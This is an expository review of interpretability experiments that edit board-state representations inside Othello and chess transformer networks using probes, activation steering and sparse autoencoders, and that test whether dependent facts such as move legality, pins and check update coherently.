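# Editing one concept inside Othello and chess networks, and whether related concepts and moves change with it

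## The games, the networks and which board facts depend on which

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a network trained on a board game, some patterns in the activations correspond to facts about the board, such as "a white disc lies on this square" or "no pawn stands on that one". Researchers can edit one of these facts by finding its pattern and overwriting it partway through the computation. The input stays the same, but the activations then represent a slightly different board from the real one.

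Board facts depend on one another. Who owns a disc in Othello helps decide which moves are legal, and whether a knight stands on a certain square in chess can decide whether a king is in check. An edit to one fact should therefore change some other facts and leave the rest untouched. Games are attractive for this kind of work because their rules determine which facts should change. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) say they chose chess over ordinary language because a chess position is objective, so they can check whether an edit is correct rather than just plausible.

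### Othello on a single line

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, place discs on an 8×8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc so that a row of one or more opposing discs has a disc of the player's own colour at each end. This is called outflanking, and the row may run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Every outflanked disc then flips to the player's colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs loses the turn, and the player with more discs of their colour at the end wins.

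In Othello, a move is legal if the square is empty, the disc flanks at least one opposing disc, and it is that player's turn. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) separates these three conditions to study rule violations. The flanking condition depends on discs that may lie several squares away.

Two details of the rules matter for edits. A player may not skip over a disc of their own colour to reach an opposing disc further on. Discs flip only as the direct result of a move and only in line with the disc just placed, so a disc that merely happens to sit between two opposing discs does not flip.

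Suppose four neighbouring squares in a row on an Othello board, starting at the edge, are mine, yours, yours and empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move. If I play on the empty square, my new disc and my old one enclose both of yours, so the move is legal and flips two discs. We can then change one disc at a time and check again whether the move is legal and which discs it flips.

| The line | Is the empty square legal along this line? | Discs flipped along it |
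|---|---|---|
| mine, yours, yours, empty (the original) | yes | two |
| mine, yours, **mine**, empty | no | none |
| mine, **mine**, yours, empty | yes | one |
| **yours**, yours, yours, empty | no | none |

In the second row, the disc next to the empty square has become mine. I can no longer flip your remaining disc by playing on the empty square, because I may not skip over my own disc to reach it. In the third row, the other opposing disc has become mine instead. The move is still legal, but it flips only one disc. These two edits differ only in which of two neighbouring discs becomes mine, yet only the first makes the move illegal. In the last row, my disc at the far end of the line has become yours. The edge of the board is just behind it, so none of my discs can close the line and the move is illegal.

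A move can be legal in any of up to eight directions, so one that fails along a row may still be legal along a diagonal. The edited disc also lies on a row, a column and up to two diagonals, where it may allow new moves by acting as an anchor, or rule out moves that needed an opposing disc there. Finding the effects of changing one disc therefore means checking every line through it.

### Attack, check and pin in chess

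Chess has more kinds of piece than Othello, but only a few of its rules are relevant here. Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), a rook moves any distance along its file (column) or rank (row), a bishop along its diagonals, and a queen along all of these. None of the three may pass over another piece. A knight moves to one of the nearest squares that are not on its own rank, file or diagonal. A piece attacks an opposing piece if it could capture it. A king under attack is in check, and players may not make a move that puts or leaves their own king in check.

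A pin follows from these rules without needing one of its own. If a piece is all that stands between its king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen, moving it off the line would expose the king, so it has to stay on the line. (Players also speak of a pin when the piece behind is a queen or some other valuable piece. Moving is then legal, only unwise.)

Suppose it is White's turn in a chess position with a white king on e1, a white knight on e4, a black rook on e8 and nothing else on the e-file. The knight blocks the rook's attack down the file. It could normally jump to eight squares, but all eight moves are illegal because each would take it off the file and expose the king to the rook.

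Removing the rook ends the pin and makes the knight's eight moves legal, provided no white piece occupies the destination squares and no other enemy piece pins the knight. The squares the knight attacks do not change, because under FIDE rules a piece attacks a square even if moving there would expose its own king.

Removing the knight instead opens the rook's line to e1 and puts White's king in check. White must now move the king to a safe square, capture the rook, or put a piece in between. Every other move is illegal, including pawn moves on the far side of the board that were legal before. The king can no longer move to e2, which the knight had shielded, because the rook now attacks that square. Castling, the joint move of king and rook, is also illegal because the rules forbid it while the king is in check.

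This is a harder test than any in the Othello work. Changing a disc affects squares that share a line with it. Removing a knight can affect nearly every white piece, wherever it stands, because it can change whether the white king is in check. A network that updated only the area around the edited square would be roughly right in Othello but badly wrong in chess.

### Layers and the residual stream

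All the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes its input as a series of tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. In these networks, a token may be a move, a single character of a written game, or a square of the board. For each token, the network keeps and updates a list of several hundred numbers, a vector called the residual stream.

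The computation passes through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. Then a small subnetwork, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's vector by itself. As an article in the online Transformer Circuits Thread describes it, both parts read from the residual stream and write their result back by adding to it. If x is the vector at the start of a layer, then

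x′ = x + Attention(x)
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer the network converts the vector into a score for each possible output and the scores into probabilities.

Each layer adds to the stream without replacing what earlier layers wrote, so a fact computed in layer 2 can still be present at layer 7, whether or not layer 7 uses it. A researcher can edit the stream in the same way, by adding a vector to it and letting the remaining layers run.

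### Three kinds of network

The best-studied of them is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves such as "F5, D6, C3" (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). It has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per token. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). The network receives only the moves, not the board, the rules or even which squares are adjacent.

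Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on four-fifths of about 140,000 human tournament games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million synthetic games in which both sides played random legal moves. The synthetic version's first choice is illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot account for this, because the network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time when Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games, from its training data. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network puts on illegal moves, and found that it grows as the game goes on but reaches only 7.1% at move 58.

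The network trained on synthetic games learns only which moves are legal, because those games consist of random moves with no strategy. Its output is in effect a list of the moves it predicts to be legal, so it is unusually easy to check whether an edit has changed that list correctly.

A second group of networks does the same with written chess games. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two of them, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each token is a single character of ordinary chess notation (e.g. "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The larger network makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and beats the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish in 64% of games. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), an earlier account of the project, lists check, checkmate,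 castling and pinned pieces among the rules such a network learns without being given them. Davis and colleagues trained a similar 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, written in a notation that gives the starting and landing square of each move.

These networks imitate people who are trying to win, so when a chess network gives a move almost no probability, the move may be illegal or just bad. Researchers can still check whether the moves the network outputs are legal.

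Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a different sort of thing. It is a full chess engine, and the part that interests researchers is its policy network, which proposes moves without searching ahead through variations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) returns to the same one. Each of the 64 squares is a token with its own residual stream. The input contains the board itself, in the form of twelve grids that mark where each type of piece stands for each side, together with a table of which squares some piece could reach from which others. Attention runs between all squares in both directions, whereas in the move-text networks a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before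 it. (Leela also rescales the residual stream as it goes, so the picture of pure addition holds only approximately for it.)

A network that reads move text must first compute where the pieces are, while Leela receives their placement as input. Leela has to compute what follows from that placement, such as attacks, threats and good replies.

Leela's final output can't show whether an edit has made an illegal move legal. The network gives every pair of squares a score as a possible move, and then a mask sets the scores of illegal moves to minus infinity. The mask is based on the real position, so an edit doesn't change it. Deleting the black rook from Leela's activations in the example above would still leave the pinned knight's moves with zero probability in the final output, even if every internal fact changed as it should. Tests of legality in Leela therefore have to use the scores before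 the mask, or other facts inside the network.

### Reading a fact is not the same as finding it in use

To edit a board fact, a researcher first has to find it, and the usual tool is a probe. This is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input and learns to predict some fact about the board. The network itself stays frozen. In a linear probe the classifier is about as simple as it can be:

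p = softmax(W·x)

Here x is the residual stream vector and W is a table of learned weights with one direction for each answer, such as mine, yours and empty. The probe measures how strongly x points in each direction, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. A linear probe can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the fact must already be present in x in a simple form.

Li and colleagues found no such simple form in Othello-GPT. Their linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while a more powerful two-layer probe brought the error down to 1.7%. The linear probes did poorly because they were trained to label each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead used the labels mine, yours and empty, relative to the player whose turn it is, and a linear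 probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. The network predicts moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc turns a position for Black into the same problem for White. A direction that means "mine" stands for black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe trained to detect black picks up only a signal that keeps changing sign.

A chess square has thirteen possible states (empty, or one of six pieces in two colours), more than an Othello square. Karvonen's best linear probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly. The same kind of probe gets 74.7% on an untrained network, so training the network adds about 25 percentage points.

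Probes can also read facts that depend on the placement of discs. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to identify which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 97%. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell apart the three ways of breaking the rules. So the activations encode at least some consequences of a position as well as the position itself, and a researcher can probe for both after an edit.

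None of this shows that the network uses what a probe finds. The probe may be computing the board facts itself. In the extreme case, Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the same concern as a reason to prefer linear probes. But even a linear probe may find information that is in the activations but that the network never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

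Suppose a network computes who owns a certain disc in layer 3, uses this in layer 4 to determine which moves are legal, and never uses it again. The ownership fact stays in the residual stream, so a probe at layer 6 can still decode it perfectly, but editing it there changes the probe's output and not the move. A probe that decodes a fact well may therefore be useless for editing it, which Davis and colleagues call the causal gap.

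Editing a board fact in the activations tests whether the network uses it. If the output changes as the rules predict, the network was using that fact or something closely tied to it. Li and colleagues made the first such edits in Othello-GPT and found that its predicted moves largely matched the edited board. Facts that depend on other facts, such as legality, need the same test, because reading legality from the activations with a probe doesn't show that the network derives it from the discs the probe reads. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests of their legality directions to later work.

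### What can happen after an edit

The standard of comparison is the edited board, the position you would get by making the same change to the real board by hand. In Othello, this position need not be reachable in a game, since the rules determine the legal moves for any arrangement of discs. Half of Li and colleagues' test cases use unreachable positions. In chess, however, deleting a piece can leave the side that has just moved in check, which no legal game allows, and Jenner and colleagues discard such positions when they generate altered boards. The edited board also doesn't determine which discs the latest move flipped, because that depends on the game's history, and changing a disc leaves it unclear what that history should now be.

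A dependent concept is a fact whose value under the rules depends partly on the edited concept. Examples are the legality of the empty square in the Othello line, the number of discs a move there would flip, the knight's pin and the check on e1. In a *coherent update*, every dependent concept takes the value the rules give for the edited board, and all other facts stay as they were. If B is the real board and B′ the edited one, each fact f should end up with the value f(B′). This condition also covers facts that do not depend on the edit, because for them f(B′) equals f(B).

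If the chess network updates coherently, deleting the rook from e8 makes the knight's moves available, while the knight stays on e4 and attacks the same eight squares. In Othello, changing the disc beside the empty square to mine should remove the move unless another line supports it. Changing the other opposing disc should leave the move available. Legal moves alone are a poor test of that last edit, because a network that ignored it would give the same answer for this square as one that updated perfectly. A perfect update would change the number of discs the move flips, but Othello-GPT never outputs that number.

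The simplest way an update can fail is that the edited fact takes its new value but a fact that depends on it keeps its old one. For example, the network may represent a rook as gone but still represent the knight it was pinning as pinned.

*Reversion* means that the edited fact itself returns to its original value in later layers. This can happen in a move-text network because the tokens for earlier moves still encode the real game, and later layers can draw on them again. In one case, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and one layer later their probe showed it in its old colour again. They had to repeat the edit in the following layers to make the change last.

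*Spillover* is a change in a board fact that the edit should have left alone. After the Othello line is edited to "mine, yours, mine, empty", the remaining opposing disc sits between two of mine. A network that had learned that enclosed discs flip, but not that a move must enclose them, might flip that disc too. In a cruder case, Karvonen deleted a white pawn on c2 from a chess network's activations. The pawn vanished as intended, but the probe's picture of the other pawns became less distinct.

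Researchers often can't distinguish these failures from the final move alone. If a researcher deletes the rook on e8 in a move-text chess network and the knight's moves remain improbable, there are three possible explanations. The network may have restored the rook two layers later, which would make the pin correct again. The rook may have stayed deleted while the network still represents the knight as pinned, which would be a real break between two connected facts. Or the knight may be free but have no good moves. Reading probes for the rook and the pin at every layer between the edit and the output can distinguish these cases.

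## Changing one disc in an Othello network and the legal moves that follow

The most direct check on an edit to Othello-GPT is whether its predicted moves become the legal moves on the edited board. Two teams have tested this on sets of a thousand positions each. They write the new disc into the activations differently but score the result the same way.

### Adjusting the activations until the probe reports a new board

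Li and colleagues begin each test with a partial game, one occupied square and the colour its disc should have instead. They feed the network the partial game and let it compute normally up to a chosen layer. There they take the residual stream vector x at the last token, since the network predicts the next move from that token, and pass it to their two-layer probe. The probe reports the real board B, and they want it to report the edited board B′. They measure the gap with a loss L, which is small when the probe gives B′ a high probability, and shift x a little in the direction that lowers it:

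x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here α is the step size. The method is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks by adjusting their weights. In this edit, it changes only the activations, while the weights of both the network and the probe stay fixed. After a number of steps, the probe's output matches the new disc, and the next layer runs on the altered vector.

Because later layers can bring the old colour back, the team repeats the whole procedure after every layer up to the last. Starting at layer 4 worked best, which makes five edits in all. Starting earlier disturbs layers that do not yet represent the board reliably. Starting in the deepest layers changes the probe's output but not the predicted moves, and the team suggests that too little computation remains for the network to adapt to the new board. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper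 on how to define a "world model", editing only one layer in the original experiment still moved the predictions the right way, but less successfully.

### Adding one direction

Gradient descent was necessary because the two-layer probe has no fixed direction for "black". The change that turns a white disc black depends on the current value of x, so the method has to compute it each time. Nanda guesses that this probe combined two simpler facts, which colour is to move and whether the disc belongs to that player, to get the disc's colour.

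Labelling discs as mine or yours removes the need for that combination. Nanda used colour labels to train separate linear probes on Black's turns and White's turns, and the directions they learned were nearly opposite, as expected if the network uses a single mine-or-yours direction throughout. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later found that, for the same network, knowing which squares hold a disc is enough to explain the 74.5% accuracy of a linear probe trained on black and white, so that probe had learned very little about colour.

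Once each square has a fixed direction for each state, the edit is one addition:

x′ = x + αw

The vector w is the probe's direction for the desired state of the square, and α is the strength. Nanda and colleagues add the MINE direction for that square to turn your disc into mine, or the EMPTY direction to remove a disc. They do this at every layer, without gradients or search.

Erasing a disc is a new kind of test, because Li's team only flipped colours. It also produces boards that are unusual for this network. A filled square never empties in a real game, so no square is played twice in the training games, but on the edited board the emptied square may be a legal move.

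### Counting the wrong moves

If the edited board has N legal moves, the score compares them with the N squares to which the network gives the highest probability. A legal square missing from the network's top N is a false negative, and an illegal square in the top N is a false positive. The error is the total number of false negatives and false positives.

The null-intervention baseline is the error of the network's unedited predictions, scored against the edited board. This error is fairly small because flipping a disc changes the legality of only 2.12 squares on average in Li and colleagues' tests.

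| Edit | Average error after the edit | Null intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, flip to a reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient, flip to an unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Addition, flip (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Addition, erasure (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Both lists always have the same length, so errors come in pairs of one missing move and one wrong move. An average error of 0.12 over 1,000 positions therefore means that at least 940 positions had no errors. For erasures, at least 990 had none. Nanda's team also ran the gradient method on erasures, and its error of 0.11 was slightly worse than the simpler edit's.

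The unreachable boards matter most for the interpretation. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so they cannot have appeared in the network's training. If the network had only learned which moves tend to go with familiar arrangements of discs, it should do worst on these boards, but its error is no higher on them than on reachable boards.

### Which discs a move depends on

The same edit can show which discs lie behind a particular prediction. Li and colleagues take the network's top move and record its probability, p₀. They then edit one square, let the network finish, and record the move's new probability, pₛ. The difference

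Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ

is high if changing the square makes the move less likely. Doing this for every square and colouring the board by the results gives what they call a latent saliency map. Ordinary saliency maps trace a prediction back to parts of the input, which in Othello-GPT would be earlier moves. These maps trace it back to discs, which the network never receives as input.

In the line "mine, yours, yours, empty", the disc next to the empty square and my disc at the far end should therefore score high, while the opposing disc beside mine should score low. The maps show this pattern. When a move flips several discs in a line, only the one next to the empty square appears to contribute. Li's team describes this as slightly out of step with how people understand the rule, but it is the correct result for this method, which tests whether the move stays legal if one disc changes.

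The maps can also miss discs that a move depends on. If a move flips discs along both a row and a diagonal, changing only one of those lines can't make it illegal, so the map can be almost blank even though the move depends on both. The work on these maps leaves this problem open. A smaller problem is that a distant disc can get a faint score even if it is unrelated to the move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. If an edit in a far corner raises the number of legal moves from eight to nine, the probability of every other legal move drops from 12.5% to 11.1%.

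For the network trained on random games, the maps highlight the discs that make the move legal, and other squares nearly always score lower. The maps for the network trained on championship games are more complicated. Discs that matter for legality still tend to score high, but so do many others. Li's team attributes this to strategy, since a good move depends on the whole board and a legal one on a few lines. That is plausible, but the edits are probably also less precise on this network, because they follow a probe that misreads at least 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% at best for the network trained on random games. This may account for some of the extra high scores.

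### What the error count leaves out

The error count is lenient because it takes exactly as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there are legal moves, and ignores their probabilities. If an edit should reduce ten legal moves to nine, the score is perfect as long as the newly illegal move ranks below the other nine, even if its probability only falls from 10% to 9%. A newly legal move only has to rank above the illegal ones, however improbable it remains.

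Nanda's first edits were of this second kind. He made them at a single layer, usually layer 4, by reversing the sign of x's component along the mine-or-yours direction. On an unedited game, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. After his edits, newly legal moves tended to score somewhat lower than the originally legal ones, though he notes that even a rise from −11 to −4 would be a major effect. Such a rise would make a move about a thousand times more probable than before. The move would count as fully correct in the error count, even though it would be only about a seventh as probable as a move that was legal all along (1.8% against 13.5%).

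Nanda did not think the gap was important. He had hardly tuned the edits, and the network was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and makes it more likely to store the same information in several places. He also described these results as case studies and the weakest part of his investigation. In one case he had to edit at layer 3 instead, and flipping two discs at once worked only weakly.

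In an appendix, Li and colleagues also reported a stricter score, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from an even spread over the edited board's legal moves. It improved in much the same way as the error count. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses a different strict score, which doesn't supply the number of legal moves. It counts a move as predicted if its probability is above 1%, so the network must also get the number of moves right. Errors were close to zero on 1,000 new positions with a mix of flips and erasures, and they stayed close to zero when the team edited several discs at once.

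The 1% threshold is strict for moves that should disappear, because they must lose nearly all their probability, but lenient for new moves, which would pass at 1.8%. Lee and colleagues tried ten edit strengths, from 0.25 to 2.5, on every test position, and every combination of strengths when they edited several discs. If they kept the best result for each position, as their description suggests, the near-zero errors reflect the best strengths for each position, and a single fixed strength might produce more errors.

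They also built edits from a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state, then combines the two. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Edits made from the combined vectors worked as well as the ordinary ones, so a disc edit does not need a direction learned separately for its square and colour.

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) score the probabilities directly. They trained a new network of the same size on Othello and tested it on 1,000 flips, each after 20 moves. Their *edit index* covers only the squares whose legality should change. It is +1 if the predictions there match the edited board and −1 if they match the real one. The unedited network scores −0.93, and the best edits score between +0.81 and +0.83. A score of +0.82 means the predictions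 on those squares are about ten times closer to the edited board than to the real one.

A second measure, *edit fidelity*, is the share of the error in the probabilities, across all squares, that the edit removes. It ranges from 0.62 to 0.72, so these edits change the right moves in the right direction but leave roughly a third of the error, which the count of wrong moves does not measure. Brodjian and colleagues also searched exhaustively for a game that could lead to each edited board. Every method did about as well on the 555 unreachable boards as on the 441 reachable ones, which supports the older result with a stricter score.

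In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned similar representations of the board. Their method compares representations between models, so it adds evidence that the models represent the board but doesn't test what follows from changing a disc.

### Changing the disc or changing the output

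Repeated edits raise a more serious doubt, because the last of Li's five writes changes the vector after layer 8, and the network computes its move scores directly from that vector. If the change that produces the desired probe output also happens to raise the scores of the right moves, the predictions will look correct even though no layer has used the new disc to compute which moves are legal. Adding a direction at every layer has the same weakness. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), who used that method in *MetaOthello*, warn that it "may over-intervene".

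The edit fails when researchers apply it only near the end of the network, though it should still work there if it relied on this shortcut. Li and colleagues found this with their own method, and Brodjian and colleagues later measured it layer by layer. They edited the board once, at one layer, by making the smallest change to the activations that moves a linear probe's reading towards the edited board. This works best after layers 4 and 5 and fails from layer 6 on. Li's repeated procedure also fails in their network unless it starts before that point. A late edit can change the probe's reading, but the predicted moves still match the old board.

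*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear edits affect the next move only at certain layers, and concluded that Othello networks form and use their representation of the board about halfway through their layers.

The single write also reaches +0.82, almost the same as the repeated procedure's +0.83. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods use different probes, but it suggests that the later writes are unlikely to produce most of the effect. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. The strength of the edit may explain some of the difference. Adding a fixed vector can leave part of the old value in place, while Brodjian's write takes the current reading into account, and the team searched for the best layer and strength.

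Chawla and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it. In one version, called DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own, and flanked discs disappear instead of flipping. The team trained probes on ordinary Othello games and used the probes' directions to edit discs while the network was processing DelFlank games. These edits worked nearly as well as edits using probes trained on DelFlank games.

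The same disc makes different moves legal in Othello and DelFlank. A direction that acted directly on the output would bring Othello's legal moves into DelFlank and score badly there. The result makes more sense if the edit changes the disc and later layers apply the rules of whichever game is in progress. This experiment edited all eight layers and counted errors among the top predictions, so it has the weaknesses of both methods. Even so, together with the failure of late edits, it makes a direct effect on the output a poor explanation for the Othello results.

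Brodjian and colleagues' third method calls for more caution. They trained a small network, the inverse map, to produce a complete activation vector from a board, and replaced the real vector at one layer with its output. This method reaches +0.81 in ordinary Othello, which shows that the board contains nearly all the information the network needs at that layer to predict the next move. But the inverse map could have encoded some facts about legal moves in the vector along with the discs, so the result doesn't establish that later layers work out which moves are legal.

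### Games in which the edit fails

Othello is an unusually favourable case. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same network on three simplified versions of the game and tried the same edits. Two of the versions let a player place a disc next to any disc of their own, and two have no flipping. The probe score in the table is 1 for a perfect linear probe and 0 for always guessing each square's most common state. The other columns give the edit index.

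| Game | Probe score | Single write with a linear probe | Repeated gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, discs flip | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The edit fails in the last game because a disc's square alone determines its colour. Without flips, the standard placement rule fills the same checkerboard in every game. The network therefore never has to represent colour separately, and its training data has no examples of what follows when a disc on a given square has the other colour. The probe predicts colour perfectly because it only needs the disc's location.

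The game with adjacent placement and no flips is more puzzling. Its legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, the network predicts them almost as well as possible, and a probe reads the board more accurately than in real Othello. Yet no method reliably flips a disc. An inverse map fitted to a single point in the game succeeds, with an index of +0.86, but fails on turns when the other player is to move. So changing a disc can change the network's predictions, but no direction works throughout the game. Brodjian's team suggests that under simple rules a network can predict well without first working out the board from the moves so far, while the full rules of Othello leave few easier ways to predict moves. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the pattern in the table.

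Sometimes an edit fails because of the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares two kinds of linear probe on other networks, including the language model Llama-2-7B. Editing Llama along the direction from an ordinary least-squares probe left the output as far from its target as making no edit, with a loss of 13.7. Using a probe whose training penalized large weights reduced the loss to 7.1. In a second test, on a small synthetic task, the ordinary probe read its variable about ten times more accurately than the penalized one, even on new data, yet editing with it had almost no effect. A failed disc edit may therefore mean that the network doesn't use that disc, or that it uses the disc in a form that the probe's direction misses.

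## Removing or moving a chess piece inside a network and the moves that follow

In Othello, changing one disc changes whether a move is legal on only about two squares, so even an unedited network scores fairly well against the edited board. In chess, a researcher can choose a piece whose removal makes the unedited network score much worse. The two main experiments use networks that take written games as input, and both mostly delete a piece that the network is about to move.

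### Deleting the piece that is about to move

In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen first finds the network's most likely move, then deletes the piece that would make it. If the move takes the white pawn from c2 to c3, he deletes the pawn on c2. He explains that deleting a random piece would be a weak test, because most legal moves would stay legal and the network probably wasn't going to move that piece anyway. He removes the pawn from an ordinary board, to produce the edited board, and from the network's activations, but leaves the text of the game unchanged.

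In the activations, the deletion is a subtraction:

x′ = x − αp

Here p is the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2", scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. Karvonen applies the edit at four layers of his 8-layer network and at five layers of the 16-layer one. Adding the direction for an empty square as well lowered the success rate, so the final edit only subtracts the pawn's direction. His published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, tests only White's moves and never removes a king, because a legal position must include it. The code subtracts the vector at every character of the game, so the edit also affects what later layers read from earlier characters.

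The edited network then generates five moves, sampled from its probabilities, and a chess program checks whether each is legal. Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions.

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

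The unedited network makes illegal moves on the edited board mainly because it keeps moving the piece that is no longer there. The edit removes most of these errors. Karvonen could not tell whether the 8% of moves that were still illegal came from a crude edit or from a poor representation of the board, but one of his follow-up tests suggests the crude edit was the cause. An edit that is too weak leaves the old illegal moves in place, and one that is too strong makes the network write random characters. When he tried a range of strengths in every position and kept the best, about 98% of moves were legal. That is an upper bound, since he picked each strength by checking which moves were legal.

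He also edited the 8-layer network at one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing only the fifth layer scores within five points of the four-layer edit. Editing at the last layer barely improves on the unedited network's 41.0%, and editing at the first two layers makes most of the moves illegal. The edit works best around the middle layers, as it did in Othello.

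### Measuring the probability on legal moves

Davis and colleagues score the network's probabilities directly instead of sampling moves. Their network writes a move as two tokens, the starting square and the landing square, so "e2e4" becomes "e2" and then "e4". After each token it gives a probability to every possible next token. The *legal move probability mass* is the part of this probability that falls on tokens belonging to some legal move:

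P(y | B) = Σ y_v, summed over all tokens v in G_B

Here y_v is the probability of token v, B is the board used for scoring, and G_B is the set of tokens that could continue a legal move on that board. Suppose it is White's turn and the network gives 60% to the pawn on e4, 25% to the pawn on d2, 14% to the knight on g1 and 1% to an empty square. The mass is 0.99 on the real board. If we delete the e4 pawn and the network ignores the edit, the mass falls to 0.39 on the edited board.

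This score is stricter than the usual one in the Othello work, which counts errors among the top-ranked moves, because each illegal move lowers the score by the probability the network gives it. The score does not measure whether the probabilities of the legal moves are sensible, so a network that put all its probability on one legal move would score 1.

The edit again uses a probe's direction u, this time with its length tied to the activations:

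x′ = x + η · (‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖u‖) · u

LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before a layer processes it. The edit divides u by its own length and multiplies it by the length of the rescaled vector, so η sets the edit's length relative to that vector. Davis and colleagues set η to 0.5, which makes the edit half as long as the rescaled vector. To delete a piece, they set u to the negative of the probe's direction for that piece on that square.

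Across 498,058 edits, the edited network put an average of 0.888 of its probability on tokens that were legal on the edited board, compared with 0.410 without an edit. The unedited network put 0.997 of its probability on legal tokens for the real board, so the edit closed most of the gap.

Editing with a random vector of the same length left the network's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, while editing with the probe's direction left it unchanged in only 0.05%. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size. This control is fairly easy to pass, though, because in a space of 768 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to everything the network uses. Subtracting the direction for some other real piece would have been a harder comparison.

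Another control added the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game. This did worse, with a mass of 0.550 on the original board and 0.620 on the later one. Davis and colleagues think these vectors carry too much information. A simpler reason may be that six tokens are three single moves, so the network gets a mixture of two positions with different players to move.

### Sparse autoencoders can read the board but not edit it

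A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept, which would make edits more precise. Davis and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer, with 12,288 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers. To build chess edits, they trained a probe on the features and translated its directions back into the residual stream. They also built edits from the average difference in features between boards with and without a given piece.

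In a further 403,848 edits, neither method raised the mass much above the unedited 41%. The improvement was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Probes on the same features classified up to 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for ordinary linear probes and 78% for a probe on only the raw input tokens and their positions, which scores that high because so many squares are predictable. The features contain a fair amount of information about the board, but not in a form that is useful for editing it. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder groups unrelated facts together whenever this helps reconstruct the vector, because its training does not reward features that match chess pieces.

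### How strong the edit should be, and where it works

The right strength depends on how far the game has gone. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried values of η from 0 to 2 over the first 25 moves of 500 games. The best value at move x is close to

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

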